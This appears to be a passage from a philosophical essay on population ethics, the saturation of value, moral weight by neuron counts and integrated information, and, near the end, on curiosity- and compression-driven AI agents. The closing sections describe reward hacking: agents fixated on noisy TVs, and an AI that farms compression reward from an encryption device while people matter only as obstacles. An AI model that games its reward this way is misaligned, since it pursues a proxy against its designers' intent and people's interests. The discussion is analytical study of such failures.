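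The ceiling also conflicts with a principle many people accept, that some fixed benefit is large enough to outweigh a given small loss to someone badly off, whatever else the world contains. Arrhenius uses a principle of this kind in his impossibility proofs. On the Saturation View, the principle fails near the ceiling, where even an enormous benefit adds almost no value. MacAskill keeps a version limited to benefits in regions that are still far from saturated.

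### Cheap suffering

If suffering saturates in the same way as happiness, adding more suffering hardly matters once there is enough of it. Suppose the nine-cell world already contains 600,000 units of suffering of one edge type. Six cells then each have a negative intensity of 100,000, and any further amount of the same suffering lowers the world's value by less than 0.00006. One barely pleasant experience at level 0.009 adds about 0.009 if the centre has no positive intensity yet. Creating that experience along with a trillion more units of the same suffering would therefore improve the world. MacAskill calls this *cheap suffering* and considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

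He could avoid it by adding up suffering without limit and letting only happiness saturate. But then a guarantee of a billion galaxies of suffering could be better than near-certain bliss in a billion billion galaxies, if the second option carried a tiny risk of enough lives barely worse than nothing. Fanaticism would return on the negative side, along with a mirror image of the Repugnant Conclusion. He could also place the floor for suffering much lower than the ceiling for happiness. Additional suffering would then count for little only in astronomically bad worlds, but no amount of happiness could make up for suffering beyond a certain point.

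MacAskill also argues that similar results follow for any theory that sets a limit on how bad things can get and tells people to maximise expected value. Someone might think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains enormous suffering. They could then face an act that would add a barely good life in the first case and a trillion suffering lives in the second. If the universe with enormous suffering is close enough to the limit, such a theory recommends the act. Other theories therefore share this difficulty with the Saturation View, but the total view does not.

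It is also unclear whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. MacAskill weakly thinks that a hell in which everyone suffers a different torture is worse than one in which everyone suffers the worst of these tortures. Many readers disagreed, and in May he replied that the theory can treat all bad experiences as a single type, so that variety makes no difference to how bad suffering is. But if the badness of that single type still levels off as suffering accumulates, then after enough suffering of any kind, even a new and quite different kind would add almost no further badness.

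### Unusual people and distant populations

If whole lives are the bearers of value, the Saturation View favours people with unusual lives. It can recommend a small benefit for an eccentric over a larger one for an ordinary person who is worse off. MacAskill calls these people "weirdos" and "normies", and sees this as a major reason to apply the view to experiences instead. This reduces the problem, since eccentrics and ordinary people share most kinds of experience, but an eccentric's rarer joys would still get extra weight.

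A reader with an identical twin asks whether he has less moral worth than other people. On MacAskill's preferred version, the twins would count for practically as much as any other two people, because near-duplicates keep almost all their value until their number becomes vast. One function he suggests, φ(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*¹⁰)^(1/10), departs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000 halfway to the ceiling.

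This reply makes the problem rarer but does not remove it. Another reader imagines that countless people have already enjoyed perfect bliss, but nobody has ever eaten an M&M or anything like it. Giving one person an M&M could then be better than giving perfect bliss to any number of others. MacAskill's best defence is that intuitions about such numbers are unreliable, but he relies on intuitions about equally vast populations when he compares Variety with Homogeneity.

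The theory can also favour inequality. If a billion people have similar, moderately good lives, spending extra resources on one tycoon might add more variety than sharing them out. MacAskill accepts this but points out that the tycoon's life must become different in kind, which takes more than a higher income. When variety stays the same, inequality is never an improvement, and it makes the world worse if *f* gives extra weight to welfare at low levels.

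Because the Saturation View gives up separability, the value of a life can depend on distant populations. MacAskill limits this dependence with the idea of a *footprint*, the part of the landscape that a population lights. If two populations' footprints don't overlap, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. In the nine-cell model every type lights the centre, so footprints always overlap. In the full theory each experience lights only a tiny region, so the lives of aliens or ancient Egyptians would rarely matter to a couple deciding whether to have a child. MacAskill thinks that if trillions of exact replicas of ancient Egypt had already existed, it would be natural to take this into account before making another.

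If the universe is infinite, the total view may have to add up infinitely many good and bad lives, which have no definite sum, whereas the Saturation View gives every world a finite value. But if an infinite universe is varied enough, every type of experience may already have occurred infinitely often, and readers object that murder would then make no difference. The draft from Forethought discusses two responses. One is to accept that such a world cannot get any better. The other is to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that one more good life would still be an infinitely small improvement. MacAskill leans towards the second. On that response, someone unsure whether the universe is infinite should choose as though it were finite, because only infinitely small differences are at stake if it is infinite.

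### Whether a duplicate is a second experience

All this assumes that two identical brains have two experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) defends this assumption, which he calls *Duplication*, against *Unification*, the thesis that there would be only one experience with two physical bases. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no more pain, so we couldn't object to the copying on the grounds that it adds pain. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of them exists somewhere else.

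In an infinite universe the implications are worse, because every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere. If Unification were true, nobody could create any pain or pleasure that did not already exist. Unification would also undermine evidence from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but in an infinite universe some observers get a reading of 3.1 by chance. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because many more observers get it if it is correct than if it is not. Under Unification, each possible experience of either reading would occur exactly once, so the correct reading would be no more common than the wrong one.

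Bostrom then imagines splitting every wire in a conscious computer lengthwise with insulation, until two separate computers run the same program. He argues that a second experience begins when the two halves can no longer affect each other, and that there can be a fractional number of identical experiences if the insulation is imperfect or covers only some of the parts.

Duplication does not settle what the second experience is worth. Unification would make an exact copy worthless while giving full value to a life that differed only in the colour of a background object. MacAskill tried to base his theory on Unification but found that the best future would then be a huge number of lives with only trivial differences. A theory that valued a world's description length would have a similar fault. On the Saturation View, exact copies and near-copies lose value at almost the same rate, and two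 people in bliss are much better than one.

In a thought experiment from Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, all of humanity lives in a simulation, and 100 identical copies of it run on separate computers that never interact. The owners are short of money and can either keep one copy running or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. Both options save one copy on average, and any particular copy has a 1 per cent chance of surviving either way. Dai would still save one copy for certain, because further copies seem to add little once one is safe.

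He recognises that this intuition has limits. If copies of us exist in other branches of quantum reality, the intuition seems to imply that we need not worry much about dying, which he does not accept. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* also describes a tension between the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and the view that extra copies do not count at all. One commenter on Dai's post tests the intuition by supposing that someone else is already running another 50 copies. The gamble then seems less reckless, which suggests that people mainly want to avoid losing everyone.

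MacAskill's preferred version of the Saturation View gives Dai little support. If φ is nearly linear until there are trillions of copies, 100 copies are worth almost 100 times as much as one, and the two options are almost equally good. A function that saturated quickly would favour saving one copy for certain, but it would also give near-duplicates little value in ordinary cases. The theory cannot both count twins almost as fully as strangers and explain why the last 99 of 100 copies seem to matter so little.

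A rescue case makes the trade-off sharper. Suppose someone can save either eleven exact copies of one person or ten people who are all different, and everyone is equally happy. Many people find ten varied lives more valuable than ten identical ones. But the eleven could protest that they outnumber the ten and that each of their lives matters as much to the person living it as any other life does. The table gives each life a welfare of 1 and assumes that nobody else exists and that different people light separate cells.

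| View | Eleven copies | Ten different people | Better rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 11 | 10 | The eleven |
| Total view with Unification | 1 | 10 | The ten |
| Saturation View with φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1) | 0.92 | 5 | The ten |
| Saturation View with φ almost straight | Just under 11 | About 10 | The eleven |

The objection is strong because the copies lose nothing by being alike. None of them is bored, and none need know that the others exist. A commenter on Dai's post supports the opposite intuition with a case in which only two people can survive out of nine copies of Bob and one Alice. He would save Alice and one Bob, and thinks a theory that called for a random choice would be missing something. But two people survive either way, so preferring Alice requires only that variety have some value and does not show that variety can outweigh an additional life.

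### Discounting by number instead of likeness

Variable value views, such as the one in Hurka's *Value and population size* (1983), discount additional people according to the size of the population, however alike or different those people are. In one simple version, a world of *N* people with average welfare *Q* has the value *Q* × *N*^α, where α is between 0 and 1. This version approaches the total view as α approaches 1 and the average view as α approaches 0.

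These views do not solve the monoculture problem. Homogeneity has as many people as Variety and a higher average, so they rank it higher for every α. They also rank the eleven copies above the ten different people. With α = 0.8, the eleven have a value of 6.8 and the ten a value of 6.3.

Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, doubt that these views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in a way that should satisfy its critics. They start from the premise that adding a well-off professor from a rich country today would not make the world worse. But if humanity has a long and prosperous future, she will be much worse off than the average person who ever lives, so adding her lowers the average. In a very large population, the increase in numbers makes up for this only if α is at least 1 − 1/γ, where γ is the average person's welfare divided by hers. If the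 average is three times as high as hers, α must be at least 0.67, and if it is five times as high, at least 0.80.

With α at 0.80, about 5.6 million people at level 0.1 are better than 1,000 people at level 100. With α at 0.67, it takes about 32 million. A variable value view still avoids the universal claim that *every* happy population is worse than some enormous population of lives barely worth living, at least in versions where the value of numbers has an upper limit. But it accepts many particular trades of the kind people find repugnant. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, conclude that under realistic assumptions, two leading views of this kind are "nearly totalist".

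The professor's case doesn't count against the Saturation View, because adding a good experience to a finite world always makes it better. But the view faces a similar objection about particular trades. Low-welfare confinement guarantees only that *some* happy world is better than every world of barely good experiences, and a happy world of ordinary size may not be better than all of them. MacAskill thinks coming close to the ceiling would take trillions of trillions of different lives or experiences. If it takes a trillion trillion lives, ten billion happy people can cover at most one part in a hundred trillion of the landscape. Unless barely good lives are limited to an even smaller share, enough of them would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives.

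## Complexity of mind as a measure of how much a being counts

The axiologies considered so far give every being a number for its welfare, and they take for granted that a chicken's number and a person's are on the same scale. Many welfarists think that the complexity of a being's mind bears on how the two compare. Complexity could play any of three roles:

- **Evidence:** the more complex a being's brain, the more likely it is that the being feels anything.
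- **Multiplier:** the same pleasure or pain counts for more in a more complex mind.
- **Condition:** some kinds of welfare, such as enjoying a novel or dreading next week, are possible only for minds of a certain complexity.

Suppose a crab touches a hot plate, and someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that crabs can feel. If she treats complexity only as evidence that an animal can feel, she gives the crab's pain 30 per cent of the weight she would give the same pain in a dog, and full weight if researchers prove that crabs feel. If she treats complexity as a multiplier, she still discounts the crab's pain after the proof, because the crab's mind is simpler. If she treats complexity only as a condition for richer kinds of welfare, she counts the crab's pain in full, but the dog can also suffer in ways the crab can't, such as missing its owner.

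In all three roles, experiences rather than complexity bear the value. An intricate machine that feels nothing has no welfare to multiply, so Clockwork remains worthless. A multiplier also makes bad experiences worse, so torment in a complex mind would be worse than the same torment in a simple one. Vidal and Delahaye's theory instead implies that more intricate torment is more valuable.

### Weighting by neurons

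Neuroscientists can count neurons, so several writers have proposed using the number in a brain as a rough multiplier for how much a being counts. Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* examines the idea for Rethink Priorities, an organisation that has studied how to weigh the interests of different species. A human has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 390 times as many as a chicken, which has about 220 million. An elephant has about three times as many as a human.

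Under simple proportional weighting, one unit of a person's welfare counts as much as 390 units of chicken welfare. Shriver considers a choice between raising the welfare of ten people by two points each and doing the same for 5,000 chickens. The people gain 20 units. The chickens gain 5,000 × 2 ÷ 390, or about 25.6 human units, so it is better to help the chickens. (Shriver's own figure is 12.8, which favours the people, but it leaves out the two points.)

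Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* gives MacAskill's figure of about 69 billion chickens eaten each year. If animals are weighted in proportion to their neurons, these chickens count for as much as 177 million people, or about 2 per cent of humanity. This fits MacAskill's tentative conclusion, which Shriver quotes from a draft, that the weighted interests of farmed animals are fairly small compared with those of humans. But the same weighting makes one elephant count for as much as three people, which implies that a rescuer should save one elephant rather than two people.

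Some decisions hardly depend on the exact weights. The blogger Scott Alexander calculated that a cow provides 405,000 calories and a chicken 3,000, so one cow replaces 135 chickens. Eating beef would therefore do more harm per calorie than eating chicken only if a cow counted for more than 135 chickens. He estimated that a cow has about six times as many cortical neurons as a chicken.

### Why neuron counts are not enough

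One argument for neuron counts is that they match common intuitions. Most people rank humans above chimpanzees, then dogs, chickens and fruit flies, and the counts fall in the same order. Shriver replies that a ranking by cuteness would also match many intuitions, but cuteness should not determine how much a being's pain counts.

The number of neurons is also an imprecise guide to how much information a brain can process. That depends on how many connections the neurons have, how fast signals travel and how often the neurons can fire. Large animals need many neurons just to sense and move their bodies.

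Even an exact measure of processing would not measure feeling. Shriver reports an experiment by Teutsch and colleagues in which repeated painful stimulation over eight days increased the volume of grey matter in several brain regions. But studies of chronic pain more often find that grey matter decreases in regions associated with pain. Wager and colleagues could tell from brain scans, with more than 90 per cent accuracy, whether someone was in acute physical pain. They had to look for a pattern in which some areas became more active and others less, so a count of active neurons would not have been enough.

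Shriver also imagines replacing one connection in a small circuit with a chain of five neurons that only pass the signal along. The circuit now has 62.5 per cent more neurons but turns the same inputs into the same outputs, and it is hard to believe that its moral weight has risen by the same proportion. Defenders of neuron counts can answer that evolution and development remove most redundant neurons, so real brains rarely contain such chains. The example will also not persuade someone who thinks consciousness depends on what a brain is made of as well as what it does.

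Another argument is that more neurons bring more intelligence, and that more intelligent beings matter more. But bees behave in sophisticated ways with few neurons, and most people do not think that a genius's headache matters more than a child's. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since a patient can remind herself that a painful treatment will soon end, while a simpler animal may not be able to.

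A more promising idea is that extra neurons allow finer evaluation. Suppose one animal can distinguish ten levels of pleasure and another a hundred. Shriver takes two accounts of the difference from an unpublished draft by Henry Shevlin. On the *compression account*, the extra levels fit between the same extremes, so the second animal is more discerning but can't feel better or worse than the first. On the *expansion account*, the extremes are further apart, so the second animal has more to gain and lose. Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer the expansion account. If that account is right, the second animal's best experiences already have higher welfare, and multiplying that welfare by its neuron count would count the difference twice.

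Shriver still considers neuron counts better than nothing, because economists usually give animals no weight at all. Shriver would also leave room for the possibility that a shrimp's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a person. Rethink Priorities recommends combining neuron counts with other evidence, such as whether a species has particular capacities relevant to welfare. But if the capacities are what matter, it is unclear what neuron counts add to a combined score once researchers have looked for the capacities directly.

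### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed a measure that applies to any physical system, with or without neurons. His *integrated information theory* starts from features that he finds in every experience. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), an experience exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unitary, definite and structured. Seeing a red ball, for example, is one experience rather than separate experiences of redness and roundness. The theory requires the physical basis of consciousness to have corresponding properties, including parts that affect one another in a way that makes them a single whole.

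The quantity Φ (phi) measures this integration. Tononi has revised its definition several times. *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, explains an early version. For each way of dividing a system into two parts, A and B, the calculation sets A at random, holds B fixed, and measures in bits how much B's next state varies. It then swaps the roles of A and B and adds the two results. Φ is this sum for the division that makes it smallest after an adjustment for the sizes of the parts.

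Suppose each of two switches copies the other's setting at every step. A random setting of either switch produces one bit of variation in the other, so Φ is 2 bits. If each switch keeps its own setting instead, Φ is 0. Φ is also 0 for four switches as a whole if they form two separate copying pairs, even though each pair is integrated, because separating the pairs cuts no connection.

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that consciousness comes in degrees and that even some very simple systems may have a little, but that a heap of sand or a group of people has none of its own. They also think a digital computer would experience next to nothing, even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain. If the 80 billion richer minds in the replacement case ran on digital computers, a welfarist who accepted their view would place almost no value on those minds' existence.

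Φ is attractive because it puts bats, octopuses and machines on a single scale. The philosopher Adam Pautz (2015) writes in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* that Φ is supposed to fix the precise "amount" of consciousness in a system, so that ten times the Φ means ten times the consciousness. But he questions what an amount of consciousness is. In a response published in Horgan's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, Pautz considers whether it could be the number of experiences, their intensity or the information in them.

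None of these is welfare. The view from a tower contains more detail than the feeling of a warm bath, but it may be less pleasant. A being with a high Φ could be in bliss, in agony or indifferent, so Φ could at most be a multiplier on welfare. If Φ measured intensity, multiplying by it would again count intensity twice, because a more intense pain already has a lower welfare number.

The theory also has the strange implication that a population could shrink without anyone dying. When candidate conscious systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* points out that if people communicated so intensely that their group's Φ exceeded their own, the group would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious, so a population of a hundred would become a population of one.

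### Aaronson's objection and Tononi's reply

Aaronson objects that Φ can be enormous in systems that nobody would call conscious. His main example is a system that multiplies a long list of numbers by a fixed table, called a Vandermonde matrix, so that no part of the calculation is independent of the rest. Engineers use closely related arithmetic to correct errors on CDs and DVDs. With a list of about 10^14 numbers, which he thinks existing computers could handle, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain. Aaronson argues that sparse circuits, in which each gate connects to only a few others as in real hardware, can integrate information almost as thoroughly.

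Tononi accepted the conclusion. In a reply quoted in Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he also held that even a flat square grid of XOR gates is conscious. An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Aaronson estimates that the grid's Φ is about the square root of the number of gates, so a grid with a hundred times as many gates has ten times the Φ, and a large enough grid would have a higher Φ than a brain. A single row of gates has a tiny Φ, however long it is.

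Tononi argued that a theory of consciousness should answer to established facts about the brain and not to common sense. His best example is the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, and the theory can explain why, since its modules have few connections with one another. (This is awkward for neuron counts too, because the cerebellum contains about 80 per cent of the neurons in a human brain.)

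Aaronson replies that if Tononi counts the cerebellum as a success for the theory, he must also count the grid as a failure. If scientists may assume that the cerebellum is unconscious, they may assume the same about a grid of gates. He compares the theory to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. People would conclude that the thermometer was broken, because part of what we mean by "hot" is that it describes boiling water and not ice.

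Tononi also tried to show that a conscious grid is plausible. Someone who stares at a blank wall is aware of countless locations, each left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. He argued that some physical mechanism must specify these relations, and that a grid has the right structure to do so. Aaronson replies that a rope also looks structured, with its points in order from one end to the other, yet under the theory a row of gates is not conscious.

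Aaronson has the stronger argument, since a theory that ignores all the clear cases might not be about consciousness at all. But even if Tononi were right, the grid would not automatically outweigh people. If its experience resembled the sight of an empty wall, it would be neither pleasant nor painful, and a welfarist would give it no value, however high its Φ. Only someone who valued consciousness by its amount would have to prefer a large enough grid to a person. Even then, the grid's value would not come from complexity in Kolmogorov's sense, because a short program can describe a huge grid of identical gates.

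### The adversarial test of 2025

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared Tononi's theory with a leading rival, *global neuronal workspace theory*. According to the rival theory, people become conscious of something when their brains broadcast information about it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front. Tononi's theory places consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed with neutral researchers on the predictions, and on what would count as failure, before the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

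The study had 256 participants. Researchers recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging in 120, magnetoencephalography in 102, and electrodes inside the skull in 34 epilepsy patients. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few specified targets. The images also varied in orientation, which never mattered for the task.

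| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the image? | Predicted the back of the cortex. Category and orientation were both clear there, and adding prefrontal data did not help. | Predicted the prefrontal cortex. Category was present there, but orientation was mostly absent. |
| How does the information last? | Predicted activity for as long as the image was visible. In the electrode data, 25 of 657 electrodes at the back showed this, but information about face orientation faded after half a second. | Predicted bursts when the image appeared and disappeared. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. |
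| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex. Synchrony there was only brief. | Predicted brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex. The planned measure did not support this, but an exploratory one did. |

Ferrante and colleagues consider the lack of lasting synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory. They acknowledge that their electrodes covered the early visual areas poorly. For this analysis they had only 12 there, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The most serious problem for the workspace theory was the missing burst when an image disappeared. Ferrante and colleagues did not declare a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the field's measurements are a more important problem than its theories. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have since published a plan for testing both theories in monkeys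 and mice, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

The experiment tested claims about brain regions rather than Φ itself because, as Ferrante and colleagues explain, the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly. A theorist could revise those claims and keep the mathematics. The participants were all humans who saw the images clearly. Even a complete success would not have shown that one species has more consciousness than another, let alone that its welfare counts for more.

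### Weighting by simplicity

Some discussions of UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption") suggest the opposite weighting, on which an observer counts for more the less it takes to describe where she is. UDASSA is mainly an account of which observer one should expect to be. In *Summary of UDASSA*, Hal Finney gives each thing a weight of roughly 1/2^*K*, where *K* is its Kolmogorov complexity. He suspects that the main programs for observers like us first generate a universe and then pick out the observer. The programs for two observers in one universe then differ only in the instructions for picking them out, and each extra bit halves the weight. Someone who takes ten more bits to locate therefore has about a thousandth of the weight, even if she is just as happy. Complexity adds no weight to a mind, and reduces its weight if it makes the mind harder to pick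 out. The reduction may be small, because the program that generates the universe has already produced the mind's structure, so a complex mind in an easily described place could still outweigh a simple one somewhere obscure. Exact duplicates add weight on Finney's account. His rule also gives weight to tables and to the number 3, so he has to restrict it to things similar to us before it can compare minds.

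## What an AI that maximises knowledge or compression would do

Someone who thinks that knowledge or complexity is the highest good could, in principle, build a machine to produce as much of it as possible. Computer scientists have defined several measures of learning precisely enough for a machine to pursue. Most of these researchers wanted machines that explore well and had no view about what is good in itself. But the ways these goals go wrong give some idea of what a much more powerful AI would do if it pursued them.

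### Surprise and the noisy television

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it more of a numerical reward. The reward usually comes from the task, such as points in a game. But an agent rewarded only for finding the exit of a large maze may never reach it, and so learn nothing. Researchers therefore sometimes add a reward for exploring. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes a 1990 system that earned reward in proportion to the errors in its predictions, on the optimistic assumption that it would learn wherever its errors were large.

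The assumption fails for noise. An agent watching random static on a television keeps making large prediction errors without learning anything, and a reward for surprise gives it a reason to keep watching. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this *noisy TV problem* to 1991.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for surprise, not for points, in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. At each step, the agent predicted a simplified version of the next image and earned a reward equal to the squared error of its prediction. These agents outscored an agent acting at random in 70 or 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how the program simplified the images. In *Super Mario Bros.*, one agent discovered 11 levels. Agents learned to avoid dying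 because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When both players in the table-tennis game Pong were rewarded only for surprise, their rallies became so long that they broke the software running the game.

Burda and colleagues suggest that looking for novelty helps players make progress because designers lay out games that way. In some games, the curious agents did worse than random ones. Their successes in other games are therefore weak evidence of how such an agent would behave in a world not designed for players.

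For the television test, the researchers built a maze of nine rooms with a goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents rewarded only at the goal never found it, while agents also rewarded for surprise usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. An agent rewarded only for surprise would have had less incentive to leave the television, because it would have had no separate reward for reaching the goal.

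One fix is to have the agent predict only those features of the image that its own actions affect. It then ignores static in the background, but this fails if the agent has a remote control that changes what is on the screen. Another fix is to reward visits to unfamiliar places, which works in small grid worlds, but many environments have too many distinct states to count. The oldest fix, from 1991, is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction errors rather than for making them.

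### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's mature version of this fix measures learning in bits. The agent stores its whole history *h*, meaning everything it has observed and done, and keeps a program *p* that reproduces this history. In the simplest version, the cost *C*(*p*, *h*) is the length of *p* in bits. When the agent replaces its old program with a new one, its reward is

*r* = *C*(*p*_old, *h*) − *C*(*p*_new, *h*).

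The number of bits saved is called *compression progress*. It is measured on two encodings of the same history, so the agent gets no reward just for taking in more data.

Suppose an agent has stored 10,000 bits of measurements of falling apples, then discovers that all the apples accelerate at the same rate. It now needs only 500 bits for the law and 2,000 for the starting points and measurement errors, so its score rises by 7,500 bits. Rediscovering the law would not raise the score further, even if the agent forgot it first, because the formula subtracts the bits lost by forgetting.

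A dark room soon becomes boring to such an agent because a very short program already describes it. White noise is boring too, because it has no shorter description. The agent does best where there are patterns it has not yet found but can find.

Schmidhuber claims that this drive explains science, art, music and jokes. Newton's law of gravity shortened the description of everything that falls, and Einstein's theory accounted for small deviations from Newton's predictions. A listener looks for a song with a pattern she can learn quickly, so she avoids one she has just heard ten times and one in a wholly unfamiliar style. A joke connects familiar ideas in a way the listener had missed. According to Schmidhuber, an observer finds the pattern with the shortest description the most beautiful among comparable patterns, but finds a pattern interesting only while its description is still getting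 shorter.

Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting during the talk, objected that people who admire a Jackson Pollock painting admire the painting itself, not the simple equations that may lie behind it. People also return to music they know by heart, when there is nothing left to compress. Schmidhuber can attribute some of this to other rewards. He explicitly excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, or of a song that someone associates with a first kiss. But his theory then covers only part of what people value in art.

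Schmidhuber's 2008 paper assumes that agents should compress their histories and sets aside the possibility that curiosity might be harmful. It does not argue that compression is morally good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, recalls that Schmidhuber went further at the summit and proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI.

### The encryption objection

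Yudkowsky replied in the question session that an AI with this goal would not need science or art. It could build a device that picks a random secret key, encrypts a very regular stream of bits with it, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key.

Suppose the stream is a million zeros and the key has 256 bits. The encrypted stream looks random, and there are 2^256 possible keys, far too many to try, so the AI has to store all million bits. Once it has the key, it can instead store the key, a decryption program and an instruction to write a million zeros. The decryption program takes perhaps a few thousand bits, and the AI can reuse it for every later stream. Each new key therefore saves almost a million bits, and the device can repeat this forever.

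No kind of research could give the AI much more reward from the same amount of data. The AI can't save a bit that it never received, so its total reward cannot exceed the amount of data it takes in. Each round of the device delivers 1,000,256 bits, including the key, and lets the AI save about a million of them, or 99.97 per cent of the maximum. Learning a law of physics lets the AI compress only the predictable part of the data, not the measurement errors. Once it knows the law, it can compress new data that obey it immediately, so those data bring little further reward. The device keeps the reward coming by using a new key each round.

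Schmidhuber estimates that a brain could record everything a person senses in a lifetime at about 100,000 bits per second, which comes to 300 trillion bits over 3 billion seconds. A device that produced a thousand encrypted streams per second would pass this total in three and a half days. In that time, an AI could gain more reward from the device than from completely understanding everything one person ever senses. It would gain still more by building further devices and the sensors to read them, and people would matter to it only if they helped or got in the way.

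The AI would end up with an enormous list of random keys. Each key is a fact that explains almost nothing else, like the number of grains of sand on a beach. The objection therefore shows that saved bits are a bad measure of knowledge, but not that knowledge lacks intrinsic value.

### Whether a better measure would avoid it

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, the Google researcher Looks credits Steve Rayhawk with a similar objection, in which a short random seed generates a long sequence that looks like noise. Looks points out that the trick would not work on an agent with unlimited computing time. Such an agent could describe the encrypted stream with a program that tries every key until the output matches the first few hundred bits. This program is about as short as one that contains the key, so learning the key shortens the description by almost nothing.

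Schmidhuber also considers a measure that adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length, so that halving the running time lowers the total by one bit. Looks finds that the reward for learning the seed is also small under this measure. In the example with the 256-bit key, the reward for skipping the search would be roughly 240 bits instead of a million.

But he admits that the theory is meant for machines with limited computing power, which could never run the search. They would have to store the million bits and would receive the full reward when the key arrived. His remedy is *weighted compression progress*, which gives no value to compressing pseudorandom sequences and some value to compressing the contents of books or pictures of faces. This blocks the device, but it requires someone to decide which data are worth understanding, which is most of what a theory of the value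 of knowledge was supposed to explain.

His other caveat is that people are impatient. Experiments suggest that they discount a reward *r* at a delay of *t* to roughly *r*/(1 + *t*). With *t* in days, someone who can have 10 units of enjoyment now or 15 tomorrow values the 15 at only 7.5 and takes the 10. Ten days in advance, the same person would prefer to wait for the 15. People therefore tend to spoil their pleasures by rushing them. Looks thinks they find art most rewarding when it prevents this, as a film might by revealing its plot at a fixed pace, and compression progress alone would not predict that preference.

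Another reply to Yudkowsky accepts that compressing observations is valuable, but attributes the problem to the agent being part of the world and so able to manufacture its own data. The theory assumes that the world supplies the history and the agent interprets it. On this view, designers should keep the goal and stop the agent from setting itself puzzles.

It is hard to rule out rewards for self-made data without losing much of what made the goal attractive. Physicists also create data, by running experiments. Schmidhuber describes how rewarding it was to find, after hundreds of failed attempts, the simple geometry from which he could construct certain drawings. A rule against such rewards would exclude his drawings along with the encryption device. Allowing the drawings but not the device would require a standard for telling worthwhile patterns from worthless ones, which counting bits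 does not provide.

### Agents that seek knowledge of their world

One can also reward an agent for finding out which world it is in. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs a higher initial probability, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to prove what an ideal learner would do. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* removes the external reward, leaving the agent with only the goal of exploring its world completely.

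Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give such an agent the utility function

*u*(*h*) = −*ρ*(*h*),

where *ρ*(*h*) is the total initial probability of all environments consistent with the history *h*. Suppose there are four possible environments, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An experiment that rules out the first lowers *ρ* from 1 to 1/2 and raises utility from −1 to −1/2. The agent counts only its utility at a fixed distance in the future, so it will pass up a small discovery now if this leads to more knowledge later.

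Orseau proved that an agent of this kind is asymptotically optimal for a class of planning horizons, meaning roughly that in the long run it does as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start. *AIXI* can settle into worse behaviour. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes a closely related agent whose utility is −log *ρ*(*h*), measured in bits.

Both versions work well in a deterministic environment, but *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that a rich enough source of noise would trap them and stop them exploring. They have an extreme form of the noisy TV problem, because every toss of a fair coin halves the probability of the history so far and so raises their utility, even if they already know that the coin is fair.

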